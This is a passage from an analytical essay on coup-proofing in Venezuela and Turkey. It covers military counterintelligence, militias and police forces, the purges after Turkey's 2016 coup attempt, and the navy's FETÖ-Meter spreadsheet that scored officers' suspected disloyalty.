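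These posts made obedience more profitable and a change of government more dangerous, because many of the officers who profited had broken the law. Trinkunas describes widespread corruption and says that some senior officers have links to international drug trafficking. Honest officers had usually ignored the corruption to keep their jobs, and they might fear that a new government would blame them as well. In 2002, Vásquez Velasco could hope to avoid prosecution by refusing an order, but by the 2010s a compromised officer could reasonably think that only the government's survival would protect him from it.

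### The militia, the police and armed civilians

Chávez set up a military reserve under presidential command in 2005 and turned it into the Bolivarian Militia by decree in 2008. A 2020 law made it a full branch of the armed forces. It has its own chain of command, which runs to the president and bypasses the defence ministry and the high command. It allegedly has hundreds of thousands of members, but Trinkunas writes that most are part-timers with little training and poor equipment. An officer planning a coup would have to worry mainly about the crowds the militia could put in the streets, since even unarmed crowds had helped bring Chávez back in 2002.

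After 2011 the government authorized the National Guard, a militarized police force, to double to a nominal 80,000 members. It cut recruit training from two years to six months to reach that number. The Guard is the army's institutional rival and handles protests, so its growth meant that a president would less often have to ask the army to face civilians, as Chávez had in 2002.

Maduro added a special police unit, the FAES, in 2017. His government also tolerated armed civilian groups in the cities, as well as criminal gangs and Colombian insurgents in rural and border areas. Trinkunas argues that Maduro let such groups control territory to secure their loyalty, and that any officer who rebelled might have to fight them. These allies were unreliable. In 2021 the government fell out with one Colombian faction in the border state of Apure, and the army performed poorly against it.

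An officer who refused an order was also less likely to stop it, because so many other forces could carry it out. He might take all the risk of refusing without saving anyone.

### Cuban help and military counterintelligence

*How Cuba taught Venezuela to quash military dissent* (Berwick, 2019), another Reuters investigation, describes two agreements that the countries' defence ministries signed on 26 May 2008. Under the first, Cuba would help restructure Venezuela's military intelligence service and train groups of up to 40 of its officers in Havana for up to three months. Under the second, Cuban advisers would inspect military units and train soldiers. The service's main task shifted from spying on foreign rivals to watching Venezuela's own officers. In 2011 Chávez renamed it the DGCIM, adding "counterintelligence" to its title.

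Three former advisers said that Chávez turned to Fidel Castro after losing a December 2007 referendum that would have let him keep running for re-election, and that Castro told him to ensure absolute control of the military. By their account, an electoral defeat prompted the agreements, more than five years after the coup. But cooperation may have started earlier. Berwick's sources said Cuban advisers joined Chávez's inner circle soon after the coup, and a UN mission quoted in Center for Free Cuba's *Cuba's links to Iran, Venezuela and Russia* dates the written agreements to 2006. A retired general told Diálogo Américas' *The Cuban Military Take Over in Venezuela* that there were 15 secret agreements, but he is an exile who opposes the government, and the magazine belongs to the US military. Cuba's foreign minister has rejected accusations that Cuba trains, controls or intimidates Venezuela's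 forces.

The service grew from a few hundred agents to at least 1,500, or about one for every hundred members of the armed forces. Agents lived in barracks, some posing as ordinary soldiers, and the service tapped the phones of senior commanders. If it had placed its agents at random, a plotter who met eight fellow officers would have had only an 8 percent chance that at least one was an agent. Its power must therefore have come mostly from informers, wiretaps and officers' fear of both.

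In March 2018 agents arrested Igbert Marín, a lieutenant colonel who commanded an army brigade in Caracas, and accused him and eight others of conspiring. He said they were old classmates who had met socially. His wife, who is also one of his lawyers, said he had told Padrino to leave his office and see how soldiers actually felt. A military court charged him with treason. Officers who heard of the case could conclude that complaining was nearly as dangerous as plotting, so a commander with doubts about an order would have trouble finding out whether others shared them. Americas Quarterly similarly argues that distrust within the forces makes it hard for discontent to turn into a change of allegiance.

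### The decisive step

The opposition won two-thirds of the National Assembly in December 2015. The Supreme Court, which government allies controlled, voided the assembly's acts, and in October 2016 the electoral authorities suspended a petition for a vote to recall Maduro. In May 2017 he called for a Constituent Assembly to rewrite the constitution, without first holding a referendum on whether to convene it. The opposition boycotted the 30 July election for its members. In August the new body gave itself the power to pass laws.

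In July 2024 Maduro ran for re-election against Edmundo González. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner but never published results by polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, and these gave González about two-thirds of the vote.

The Constituent Assembly came a little over 15 years after the coup, and the disputed election a little over 22. The Constituent Assembly fits the definition of a decisive step better, because it openly took over the work of the last national institution the opposition controlled. The election was a clearer case of a ruler disregarding a vote, but by 2024 Maduro had few other limits left to break. Arguably neither event was a decisive step, because Maduro acted through courts, electoral officials and new institutions that gave his actions some appearance of legality, and the old National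 Assembly kept meeting after 2017, though without real power.

The 15 years also don't show how long groundwork takes. Chávez's side controlled the legislature until January 2016, so neither he nor Maduro had any reason to override it before then. If the opposition had won in 2010, Chávez might have faced the same choice as Maduro with a younger counterintelligence service and fewer generals, and nobody knows how the officers would have responded.

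### How the forces behaved

Protests against the government began in April 2017 and lasted about four months. More than 120 people died. The National Guard led most of the effort to suppress the protests. On 5 July, government supporters broke into the National Assembly and beat lawmakers, while guardsmen posted at the building did little to stop them. Maduro did not need to give an order as explicit as Plan Ávila, because suppressing protests was the Guard's usual job and civilians carried out the attack on the lawmakers.

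Some officers did resist. That June, the Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's Maduro confronts perils of his reliance on the military* reported that the military had detained dozens of junior officers accused of plotting. A week after the July vote, a former National Guard captain led a raid on an army base in Valencia, but no other units joined him.

In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president and asked the military to support him. By early February three air force generals and a major had publicly sided with him, but there were few signs of a wider break, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The military may hold the cards in Venezuela's leadership crisis* (2019). On 30 April he appeared near an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called for an uprising. The head of the civilian intelligence service defected,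 showing that surveillance agencies can be disloyal too, but no major unit followed. Guaidó blamed persecution and his inability to speak openly with officers. Trinkunas thinks Guaidó's offer of amnesty also backfired with junior officers, who believed they had done nothing that needed forgiving.

After the 2024 election, the opposition asked soldiers and police to stop obeying Maduro. Padrino and the other commanders pledged loyalty to him, the security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and no unit publicly refused orders.

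Many soldiers deserted rather than carry out orders. Leaked figures cited by Trinkunas show more than 10,000 desertions from the National Guard between 2015 and about 2020, equal to an eighth of its nominal strength. Desertion weakened the Guard but probably left it more obedient, because the least willing had gone.

### The capture of Maduro and its aftermath

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Venezuela and captured Maduro. Thirty-two Cuban military and intelligence personnel died defending him, according to Probe International's *Deaths of Cuban intelligence agents highlights Cuba's role in sustaining authoritarianism* (2026), so some of the people closest to him were foreigners. Venezuela's own commanders had failed to protect him, but none resigned. A source close to the generals told El País that their colleagues found this scandalous (*Delcy Rodríguez renueva el alto mando militar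 tras la destitución de Padrino*, 2026). Measures meant to stop officers from plotting would not have helped much against a foreign air assault. They may have weakened the defence, but a more professional army might also have failed against the United States.

After the United States seized Maduro, the officers did not take power themselves. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the armed forces declared their support for her, according to an AFP report in Noticias RCN's *Nuevo remezón sacude la cúpula de seguridad en Venezuela*. Generals who had chanted that they would never be traitors now served a government that was working with the United States. Rodríguez governed under pressure from Washington and reversed many of Chávez's and Maduro's policies.

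Rodríguez began by securing the presidential guard and the military counterintelligence agency, DGCIM. In January she appointed Gustavo González López, a former head of civilian intelligence who had also worked with her at PDVSA, to lead both. Folhapress' *Delcy troca todo o comando militar da Venezuela após demitir ministro* (2026) reports that observers saw the appointment as a way to offset the influence of the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello. On 18 March she dismissed Padrino, who had been defence minister for almost 12 years, and gave his job to González López. The next day she replaced all eight members of the high command. El País reports that many officers had resented Padrino for blocking their promotion, so the dismissals may have won her some support among officers below the high command.

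The changes continued through the summer. eju.tv's *La purga silenciosa en la Fuerza Armada de Venezuela* (2026) reported in July that Delcy Rodríguez had retired 110 generals and admirals, about 5 percent of the total if the 2019 estimate of 2,000 still held. Some may have reached the end of their service. *Delcy Rodríguez ejecutó una profunda recomposición del alto mando militar* (Barraez, 2026) reported that late that month none of the regional commanders appointed by Maduro remained. *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial en Venezuela* (Barraez, 2026) reported that by mid-August only one of the 29 heads of the smaller defence zones had kept the post he held before the US operation.

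The security system outlasted Maduro. Cuba had begun to lose its role by February, according to CiberCuba's *From absolute control to forced withdrawal* (2026), but in March the United Nations said the apparatus of repression was still intact. Cabello kept his ministry in the March changes, according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez toma sorpresiva decisión en el alto mando militar de Venezuela* (2026). The divided command probably helped Rodríguez, since no regional commander had enough troops to resist his removal.

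### Oil, votes, party and shared guilt

High oil prices can explain much of the loyalty Chávez enjoyed, because from 2005 they paid for weapons, social spending and favours to officers. They cannot explain the loyalty Maduro kept after prices collapsed in 2014. The economy had shrunk by more than 70 percent by 2021, and soldiers' salaries lost most of their value. Scarcity may even have helped him, because subsidized food, foreign currency and a share in smuggling were worth more to an officer whose salary could no longer support his family.

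Chávez was also popular. He won repeated elections, accepted his defeat in the 2007 referendum and won a 2009 referendum that ended term limits. He had little need to ask soldiers to break the law for him, so his years in office are weak evidence that the groundwork had made them willing to break it. Maduro had lost that support by the end of 2015, but his forces still obeyed him in 2017 and 2024.

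Control of the ruling party is harder to dismiss. Party loyalists on the Supreme Court and the electoral council did work that Maduro might otherwise have had to order soldiers to do. An officer who suppressed a protest in 2017 could tell himself that he was enforcing a court ruling. With an independent court, Maduro would have had to give orders that were more openly illegal, and his officers might have behaved more like Rosendo and Vásquez Velasco.

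Shared criminal exposure overlaps with the coup-proofing groundwork, because the posts that rewarded officers also incriminated them. But once Maduro fell, officers afraid of prosecution should have accepted any successor who would protect them, whereas officers devoted to him should have resisted. Trinkunas wrote in 2021 that senior officers would prefer a more competent leader from Chávez's movement who could guarantee them immunity. In 2026 they accepted Maduro's vice-president, though they may have had little choice after a foreign attack and under American pressure. Even so, Trinkunas had described their interests more than four years earlier.

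## Turkey before and after the 2016 coup attempt

Unlike Chávez, who did most of his coup-proofing after officers had tried to remove him, Turkey's government had spent years reshaping its officer corps before part of that corps attacked it on 15 July 2016. Many of the officers the government later accused owed their promotions to this reshaping.

The Turkish army had long claimed a right to supervise elected governments. It took power in 1960 and 1980, and it forced governments to resign in 1971 and 1997. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, came to power in 2002. *The New Civil-Military Relations in Turkey* (Middle East Institute, 2022) recounts how the party used Turkey's bid to join the European Union to cut the generals' formal powers. In 2007 the general staff tried to stop the AKP's candidate from becoming president by posting a warning on its website,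 but he still took office.

### The trials and the posts they opened

Also in 2007, prosecutors opened the Ergenekon investigation, in which they accused hundreds of officers and civilians of forming a terrorist organization and planning a coup. In a second case, Balyoz ("Sledgehammer"), they accused more than 300 officers in 2010 of involvement in another coup plan, and in a third they accused about 350 people of military espionage. Gürsoy reports in *The 15 July 2016 Failed Coup and the Security Sector* that courts convicted around 600 people in the first two cases, including a former chief of the general staff.

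The police and prosecutors behind the cases allegedly belonged to the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. His followers held posts throughout the Turkish state and, like the AKP, wanted to break the power of the secularist officers. Their alliance with the party ended in December 2013, when prosecutors linked to the movement opened a corruption investigation into ministers and Erdoğan's family. The government then changed its mind about the trials. In 2015 a court acquitted all 236 Balyoz defendants. According to Daily Sabah's *Supreme Military Council promoted 8 generals victimized by FETÖ plots* (2017), an expert report had shown that the key digital evidence was false. But The Globe Post (2017) wrote that people still disputed whether the trials had been wholly without substance.

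The acquittals came too late to save many officers' careers. The Supreme Military Council, which decides on senior promotions every August, passed over colonels who were on trial. *The promotion of naval colonels prevented by fictitious cases*, a Hürriyet Daily News column written days after the coup attempt, estimates that the cases blocked the promotion of about 150 naval colonels. It then counts how many of the colonels who did become admirals were by then under arrest or on the run.

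| Year | Naval colonels promoted to admiral | Arrested or at large after July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8 | 1 |
| 2011 | 7 | 4 |
| 2012 | 8 | 4 |
| 2013 | 8 | 7 |
| 2014 | 8 | 2 |
| 2015 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 23 |

The air force had a similar record. According to Gürsoy, seven of the nine colonels it promoted to brigadier general in 2012 were later accused.

If the accusations are right, the government had mistaken a shared enemy for loyalty. Gülen's followers had good reason to help Erdoğan against the secularists, but no particular reason to obey him once the secularists were gone. The break of December 2013 made surprisingly little difference. Of the 31 naval colonels promoted before it, 16 (52 percent) later became suspects, compared with seven of the 15 (47 percent) promoted in 2014 and 2015, when the government was openly fighting the movement. By then Erdoğan wanted to keep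 these officers out, but apparently he could not identify them.

These figures count accusations made in the first days, when the authorities were arresting people quickly, and do not show how many of the movement's followers would have become admirals without the trials. Court outcomes are a better check. NTV's *15 Temmuz davalarında son durum* (2026) reports that courts have decided all 289 coup cases, convicting 4,891 people and acquitting 2,870. The convicted include 135 generals and admirals, close to the 150 or so whom the government dismissed in the first year. Turkish courts therefore upheld most of the accusations against senior officers, but the government had also purged the judges.

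Who planned the attempt is still in dispute. Security forces caught five civilians with alleged ties to the Gülen movement at the Akıncı air base, the plotters' headquarters, and US records confirmed that one of them had travelled to the United States in January 2016. Gülen denied any involvement. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service said in 2017 that Turkey had not convinced him that the movement was behind the attempt. Haugom (2016), in *Turkey after the coup attempt*, thought it likely that a mixed group of officers took part for different reasons. In that case, some of the suspects in the table may have had nothing to do with Gülen, and the trials would explain less of the plot than the column indicates.

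### Who resisted on 15 July

The government was about to purge the armed forces when the plotters acted. According to a Turkish Foreign Ministry account, nearly 60 generals faced arrest and nearly 800 soldiers faced removal, and a tip-off led the plotters to strike first. *Leaked emails show list of to-be-purged generals was drafted*, published by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an organization linked to the Gülen movement, presents a list of generals drawn up before the attempt as evidence against the government. But the government also says it had names ready, so such a list is consistent with both sides' accounts. It is also consistent with Sudduth's argument that officers who expect dismissal have reason to act while they still command troops.

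On the afternoon of 15 July, a major warned the national intelligence agency, MİT, which told the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar. Akar closed Turkish airspace to military flights. His orders alarmed the plotters into starting at about 22:00, when the streets were still full of people, instead of at 03:00 as planned.

The plotters seized Akar and other top commanders, bombed parliament and put tanks on Istanbul's bridges, but they left private television on the air. Erdoğan appeared on one channel by video call and asked citizens to go out into the streets. The commander of the First Army, Ümit Dündar, said on television that the coup was illegal and would fail. Gürsoy, citing Singh, thinks these announcements kept undecided officers from joining. The general staff counted 8,651 soldiers who took part, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces. A third of them were conscripts and students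 who probably did not know what they were doing.

The attempt collapsed within about 13 hours. Excluding the plotters, 249 people died, most of them civilians. Sixty-three were police officers and only three were soldiers fighting the plotters. Some of the police died because the plotters attacked their headquarters, so the death toll overstates how much more the police fought than soldiers did. Still, most of the police sided with the government, which had dismissed 3,785 officers after the 2013 corruption investigation. Gürsoy argues that if thousands of Gülen's followers had still been in the police, they might have joined the coup.

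That purge is probably the best Turkish evidence that groundwork can affect how armed people behave in a crisis, though its effect is hard to separate from those of the plotters' early start and the crowds. Personal closeness to the ruler was a less reliable guide to how people would behave. Erdoğan had strengthened MİT's chief, Hakan Fidan, in 2012, partly to avoid being surprised by a coup, according to MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016). Yet MİT had several hours' warning and told neither the president nor the prime minister. The main opposition party has suggested that the government knew and let the attempt go ahead.

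### Ten years of dismissals

The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July, which let it dismiss people by decree. In the first weeks it discharged at least 1,700 members of the armed forces. The Stockholm Center for Freedom counts 149 of the 326 generals and admirals among those dismissed after the attempt.

The promotions council met on 28 July, less than two weeks after the attempt, and made 99 colonels generals or admirals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey’s top brass remains in posts after post-coup attempt reshuffle*. It also retired 48 generals but kept Akar and the heads of the army, navy and air force, as The Express Tribune's *Turkish military promotes 99 colonels in shake-up, top brass little changed* (2016) reported. Metin Gürcan, a military analyst cited in Proto Thema, estimated that the number of generals fell by 38 percent between March and September. If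 there were 326 at the start, about 200 remained, nearly half of them newly promoted colonels.

The purge took much longer in the lower ranks. The armed forces had dismissed about 7,600 people after one year and 16,540 by April 2019, when more than 6,000 others were still under investigation, according to Daily Sabah (2019). In July 2026 the defence minister, Yaşar Güler, put the total at 24,008 and said the state had also stripped 2,198 retired personnel of their ranks (Haber's *TSK’da tek bir FETÖ’cü kalmayacak* (2026)). The pace fell from about 7,600 dismissals in the first year to about 5,000 a year until the spring of 2019, and has averaged about 1,000 a year since. Güler promised to continue until nobody with links to the movement was left.

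Most of the people dismissed, more than 15,000, were not among the 8,651 suspected participants on the general staff's list. Investigators looked for links to the Gülen movement, partly with the FETÖ-Meter, a program that scored officers on signs of such links. Gürsoy writes that they never clearly established a connection for a number of the accused. The purge surely removed some real opponents, but it also removed officers whose colleagues knew they had done nothing.

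To fill the gaps, the government brought back some of the officers it had once helped to put on trial. The officers the council promoted in August 2017 included former Balyoz and espionage defendants. These men had their own reasons to hate Gülen's followers, so Erdoğan was again relying on a shared enemy. Another of the new generals, Davut Ala, had shown his loyalty more clearly, since plotters had shot him seven times during the coup attempt. But he had been defending an elected government, which did not show that he would break the law for one.

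### New chains of command

Before the coup attempt, the AKP had begun to remove the gendarmerie, the militarized police force for rural areas, from the general staff's control. A law of March 2015 gave civilian officials more say over its personnel. According to Daily Sabah's *Military to be restructured after coup attempt, Erdoğan says* (2016), the power to appoint and suspend gendarmes in the provinces moved from the force's own command to the Interior Ministry. Decrees issued within weeks of the attempt completed the transfer and moved the coast guard too. *Cadres decide everything* (2018), from the Polish research institute OSW, estimates that the general staff lost command of more than 160,000 people. The regular land, air and naval forces had about 362,000.

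The same decrees put the heads of the army, navy and air force under the defence ministry and the general staff under the president. They also let the president give orders to each service directly. In 2018 the general staff also moved under the ministry, but the president kept this power, and the law now required commanders to carry out his orders immediately. Before 2016 the chief of the general staff could still block the president. The Middle East Institute describes how the general staff refused in June 2015 to carry out Erdoğan's order to send troops into Syria. Under the new rules, a president facing such a refusal could give the order directly to the army commander.

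Erdoğan weakened the office of chief of the general staff but strengthened Hulusi Akar, who held it. Haugom (2017), in *An Uncertain Future for the Turkish Armed Forces*, notes that Erdoğan put officers several years junior to Akar in charge of the navy and air force, which made Akar more dominant. In 2018 Erdoğan made Akar defence minister, the first military officer in that post since the 1960 coup. Akar owed his position to Erdoğan, and a successor whom Erdoğan trusted less would inherit a much weaker office.

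Control over promotions had begun to shift from the armed forces to the government in 2010. In 2011 the chief of the general staff, Işık Koşaner, resigned after Erdoğan ignored his recommendations. By 2017 ministers formed a majority on the Supreme Military Council for the first time, with ten ministers and four officers (the chief of the general staff and the heads of the three services). The defence minister also had to approve every promotion from lieutenant upwards. The government had previously mostly approved lists that the armed forces drew up, but now ministers decided which of the officers' proposals to accept. Seven generals and admirals resigned within weeks of the council's August 2017 meeting, which Haugom reads as a possible sign of anger over political appointments.

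Changes to military education had the slowest effect. The government closed the military high schools and replaced the war colleges with a National Defence University under a civilian rector. About 16,000 students lost their places, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense chief says military stronger as FETÖ purge continues*. Graduates of religious schools could now become officers. Haugom repeats a rumour that AKP officials had recommended more than 30 percent of the new students at the army academy. Even if the rumour is true, those students were training to become lieutenants, and most will not command a brigade until the 2040s.

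### Police, watchmen and armed supporters

The police sided with the government during the July 2016 coup attempt, and the government rewarded them with more personnel and weapons. An August 2017 decree created about 30,000 police posts. According to OSW, the police special operations units had 45,000 to 50,000 well-armed officers in 2018, though this figure is hard to verify. OSW describes these units as central to the government's protection against another coup. The Interior Ministry also tried to buy attack helicopters, armed drones and air defences for the police and gendarmerie. According to the Washington Institute, this raised questions about whether the government wanted to divide the security forces and diminish the army.

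The government also revived the neighbourhood night watchmen, whose numbers had been dwindling for years. By 2020 there were more than 20,000, and that year parliament confirmed that they could carry guns, stop people and ask for identification. They add to the number of armed people on city streets who answer to the Interior Ministry.

Less is certain about armed civilians. A decree of late 2017 gave immunity from prosecution to civilians who had fought the plotters, and critics feared that it would also cover later attacks on the government's opponents. The opposition politician Meral Akşener alleged that SADAT, a private military company whose head advised Erdoğan, was running training camps, which the company denied. OSW considers it likely that SADAT trained government supporters, but the evidence it cites is mostly Akşener's claim, the decree and videos of armed men in civilian clothes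 on the night of the coup attempt.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* argues that rulers who mainly fear a coup split their security forces and limit contact between them, whereas rulers who mainly fear an uprising make them work together. It places Turkey in the first group and Egypt since 2013 in the second. That is a fair description of Turkey in 2016, but it fits the years since less well because the government's most visible opponents have been voters and protesters.

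### Votes or decisive steps?

On 16 April 2017, nine months after the coup attempt, Turkish voters narrowly approved replacing the parliamentary system with a presidential one. Erdoğan won the June 2018 election and took office under the new system that July.

Neither vote required soldiers to close a building or remove anyone from it. Erdoğan needed three-fifths of parliament to call the referendum, and the AKP did not have enough seats, so he depended on the far-right Nationalist Movement Party. According to the Middle East Institute paper, he had wanted the change since 2011 and needed both the failed coup and this party's support to achieve it. On the definition used here, a lawful amendment that voters approve is not a decisive step. Critics of the amendment object that he held the vote under emergency rule, with opposition politicians in prison, and that the electoral board accepted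 ballots without the official stamp.

The army of 2015 probably would not have stopped the referendum. Its 2007 warning had failed, and Koşaner had resigned in 2011 without threatening anyone. The purge more clearly affected matters closer to the army's own interests. Generals who had refused to send troops to Syria cooperated after July 2016, and in 2018 they said nothing when the general staff came under the defence ministry, a change they had repeatedly rejected.

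The emergency is more likely than the referendum to have been a decisive step. The day after the coup attempt, the authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges. Within a year the government had dismissed almost 145,000 public officials. In November 2016 police arrested the leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party, after parliament had lifted the immunity of the party's members of parliament with the votes of two opposition parties. These actions removed people who could have limited Erdoğan's power, and they required police officers who would make the arrests and an army that would not interfere.

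If the decisive step came that early, the purge of the army cannot have prepared the way for it, because the two happened at the same time. The groundwork would be what the government had done before July 2016, above all in the police. The failed coup also gave the arrests a justification that many Turks accepted. Gülen's followers had hurt so many groups during the earlier trials that the opposition parties said little when the purges began. A police officer who arrested a judge in July 2016 could believe he was helping to put down a coup, which may have made him more willing to obey than any promotion or threat.

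### Pilots, staff officers and recovery

The dismissals hit the air force hardest. It had 8 percent of the armed forces' personnel but 23 percent of those dismissed in the first year, roughly as expected given its large part in the attempt. By September 2017 it had 0.7 pilots for each aircraft, less than half the international minimum of 1.5 that Haugom gives. The government ordered retired pilots back to duty.

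The army was so short of senior officers that colonels commanded brigades, which had not happened since the 1930s. Many of the dismissed officers had studied abroad or served on NATO staffs, and their replacements would need years to gain the same experience. Turkey also bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. OSW interprets the purchase partly as protection against Turkey's own air force, since the government planned to put the missiles at Akıncı. The purchase led to Turkey's removal in 2019 from the programme for the American F-35 fighter.

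The damage had little visible effect on military operations. Turkish forces entered northern Syria within weeks of the coup attempt. Haugom found no demonstrable loss of combat effectiveness a year later, and noted that outside the air force and special forces, the purge had mostly affected senior ranks. OSW thought the operations were too small to test the army properly.

The evidence of full recovery comes from officials who have an interest in reporting it. In July 2026 Güler said that recruitment and training had met the need for pilots, although Daily Sabah reported in English only that they had "largely resolved" the shortage. The head of the defence university said that it had produced nearly 67,000 officers and non-commissioned officers, almost three for every person dismissed, but some of them replaced people who had retired normally. By the two men's own account, rebuilding took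 most of a decade, and neither gave a new ratio of pilots to aircraft, which is needed to confirm a full recovery.

### The lieutenants and the mayor

On 30 August 2024, after the official part of the army academy's graduation ceremony, a group of new lieutenants crossed swords and shouted that they were the soldiers of Mustafa Kemal, the republic's secular founder. They also recited an officers' oath that the armed forces had abolished. The ministry expelled three of their commanders and five of the lieutenants, including Ebru Eroğlu, who had graduated first in the class. It said it had expelled them for indiscipline, regardless of the oath's wording, because the lieutenants had ignored their superiors' warnings (*Kılıçlı yemin sonrası ihraç edilen tabur komutanı için göreve iade kararı*).

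All three commanders have won their court cases. In June 2026 an Ankara court found that one of them, Lieutenant Colonel Halit Türkoğlu, had refused the lieutenants' request and forbidden the oath, and that a pay cut would have been the proportionate punishment for failing to prevent it (*Kılıçlı Yemin Nedeniyle TSK'dan İhraç Edilen Yarbay Türkoğlu Göreve İade Edildi*). Four of the five lieutenants have lost. The fifth won and returned to duty, but the ministry appealed successfully and expelled her again, according to Samanyolu Haber's *Mahkemeden ‘kılıçlı yemin’ kararları* (2026).

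An army can reasonably punish officers who disobey a direct order, and the rulings in the commanders' favor show that judges could still overrule the ministry. But expulsion is a heavy penalty for a chant, and other young officers could easily conclude that showing loyalty to the secular republic was dangerous. The lieutenants had entered the academy after the government rebuilt military education, yet eight years of new schools, new admissions rules and civilian control had not produced a class that kept its political views private.

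The government's next major confrontation was with the civilian opposition, and the army was not involved. On 19 March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival for the presidency. Four days later a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges, which he denies. Very large crowds protested for days despite bans on gatherings. Riot police used tear gas and water cannon, and the authorities detained nearly 1,900 people within about a week. The government says the courts acted independently.

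Jailing the leading challenger comes closer to a decisive step than the referendum did, since it could decide the next presidential election before anyone votes. It required prosecutors, a judge and police officers willing to hold back a crowd, but no soldiers. Like Venezuela's National Guard in 2017, the police were doing routine work with a court's backing, so their obedience is weak evidence of what they would do if Erdoğan lost an election and told them to keep him in office.

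Turkey moved much faster after its coup attempt than Venezuela did after its own. Erdoğan had his referendum after nine months and his presidential system after two years, while more than 15 years separated Chávez's return to power from Maduro's Constituent Assembly. Much of the difference comes from the AKP having begun its groundwork about six years before the coup attempt. It had been gaining control of military promotions since 2010 and purging the police since 2013. The two governments also wanted different things from their forces, because Maduro overrode a parliament that his opponents controlled, whereas Erdoğan could change the constitution with parliament's help. İmamoğlu's arrest, which was closer to Maduro's move because it targeted an elected opponent, came eight years and eight months after Turkey's coup attempt.

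## Scoring and watching officers with software

Before the coup attempt of July 2016, Erdoğan's government could not tell which officers belonged to Gülen's movement. Afterwards, the Turkish navy tried to identify them with a spreadsheet that scored each officer. The spreadsheet became known as the FETÖ-Meter, after the government's name for the movement.

To score officers' loyalty, officials collect records on each one, such as postings, bank accounts, phone calls and family ties. They add up points for anything they regard as a sign of disloyalty and use the total to decide whether to clear, investigate or dismiss the officer. They keep watching those who stay and update the scores as new records come in. The software takes over some of the work of clerks and investigators, but the ruler still depends on the officers who remain.

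### How the FETÖ-Meter worked

*Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız 2021), a study for the British civil liberties group Statewatch, describes a Microsoft Excel program designed by Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, the head of the navy's personnel department. He staffed the unit that ran it with people close to him and officers who had stood trial in the Ergenekon and Balyoz cases. The unit opened on 11 September 2016, eight weeks after the coup attempt, but Yaycı said he had begun working on such a system seven or eight years earlier.

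He also said data was easy to get because a written request to the relevant institution was enough. According to Turkey's state news agency, the unit drew on 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies. It obtained 19 million lines of banking data and processed the call and internet records of about a million phone numbers. It profiled at least 810,000 people. They included retired officers and the spouses and children of officers, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish navy algorithm detects 4,500 allegedly Gülen-linked officers among 800,000 profiled*.

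In 2018 a pro-government journalist, Nedim Şener, published the card that listed the criteria and their points, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. The card had 58 main criteria, though Yaycı later spoke of 97, with about 290 sub-criteria. Some of them were:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading the ByLock messaging app | 4.000 |
| Donating to an organization that the government later closed | 3.000 |
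| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.800–3.000 |
| A relative whom the government dismissed by emergency decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| An account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement | 0.050–2.000 |
| Unusual changes in foreign-language exam grades | 0.800–1.500 |
| A relative with an account at Bank Asya | 0.001–1.000 |
| Training as a general staff officer | 0.150–0.700 |
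| High evaluations from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| Work as an aide or chief of staff to a senior commander | 0.100–0.400 |
| Early promotion | 0.100–0.300 |
| A posting to NATO or elsewhere abroad | 0.100–0.300 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Marriage after a very short engagement or none | 0.050 |

A score below 1 meant the navy would monitor the officer, and a score from 1 to 2 meant a thorough investigation. Officers who scored from 2 to 3 faced suspension or dismissal, and those who scored 3 or above normally faced dismissal. Şener wrote that almost nobody could score zero, and that even a zero did not spare an officer from investigation.

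If, as the government says, Gülen's followers stole exam questions and helped each other's careers, then erratic grades and rapid promotion are weak signs of membership. But one would also expect them of a talented officer. If the points simply add up, an officer with no known link to the movement would score between 0.65 and 2.3 just for general staff training, early promotion, excellent evaluations, a NATO posting and a spell as a commander's aide. The upper end of that range is enough for dismissal.

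The weights also led to odd results. Downloading ByLock counted for a full point more than taking a direct part in the coup. An officer could also gain up to 2.5 points when the government dismissed one of his relatives, so dismissals could lead to more dismissals, and the number of suspects could grow without anyone finding new evidence.

It is uncertain how many officers lost their jobs because of their scores. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reports that the program identified about 4,500 navy officers. Turkut and Yıldız write that all of the 20,311 military dismissals they count rested on it, but this is hard to believe because they also mention a separate system in the army, and Al-Monitor (2019) reported that the army was only about to start using the navy's program in March 2019. Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations*, the press release for the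 same study, gives a figure of more than 13,000. That is close to the 13,682 people whom the government removed from the armed forces by emergency decree, so it may include everyone dismissed by decree, not just those dismissed because of their scores. Yaycı called the program decision support, which does not show how often his superiors departed from it.

Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former navy officers, all of whom had fled to Europe and denied any link to the movement. The officers found one another through personal contacts, so they are not a representative sample, and they have an obvious interest in how their cases appear. But some had documents. One showed the researchers a navy paper that justified his dismissal partly by citing high grades from suspect commanders, service on international missions and a "suspicious marriage process". Another said the navy had cited his master's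 degree from Purdue University in the United States and his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam.

### ByLock and the courts

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that operated from March 2014 to February 2016. Turkish authorities say the movement developed it solely for its members, and Turkish courts have treated its use as sufficient proof of membership in an armed terrorist organization. Statewatch and Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Algorithmic persecution and unfair trials in Turkey* (2024), a submission to the United Nations, disputes this. It cites the Dutch forensic company Fox-IT, which found that people had downloaded the app more than 100,000 times from Google's public store. By 2020 the authorities had identified more than 92,000 alleged users.

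Even if many members used ByLock, the authorities could misidentify the users. One of the navy officers said the records in his case showed him online for 96 hours without a break. Another said the navy had asked the intelligence agency whether he and about 2,000 other officers were users, but filed a criminal complaint before the agency replied. He lost his job, and the agency later reported no trace of the app on his phone.

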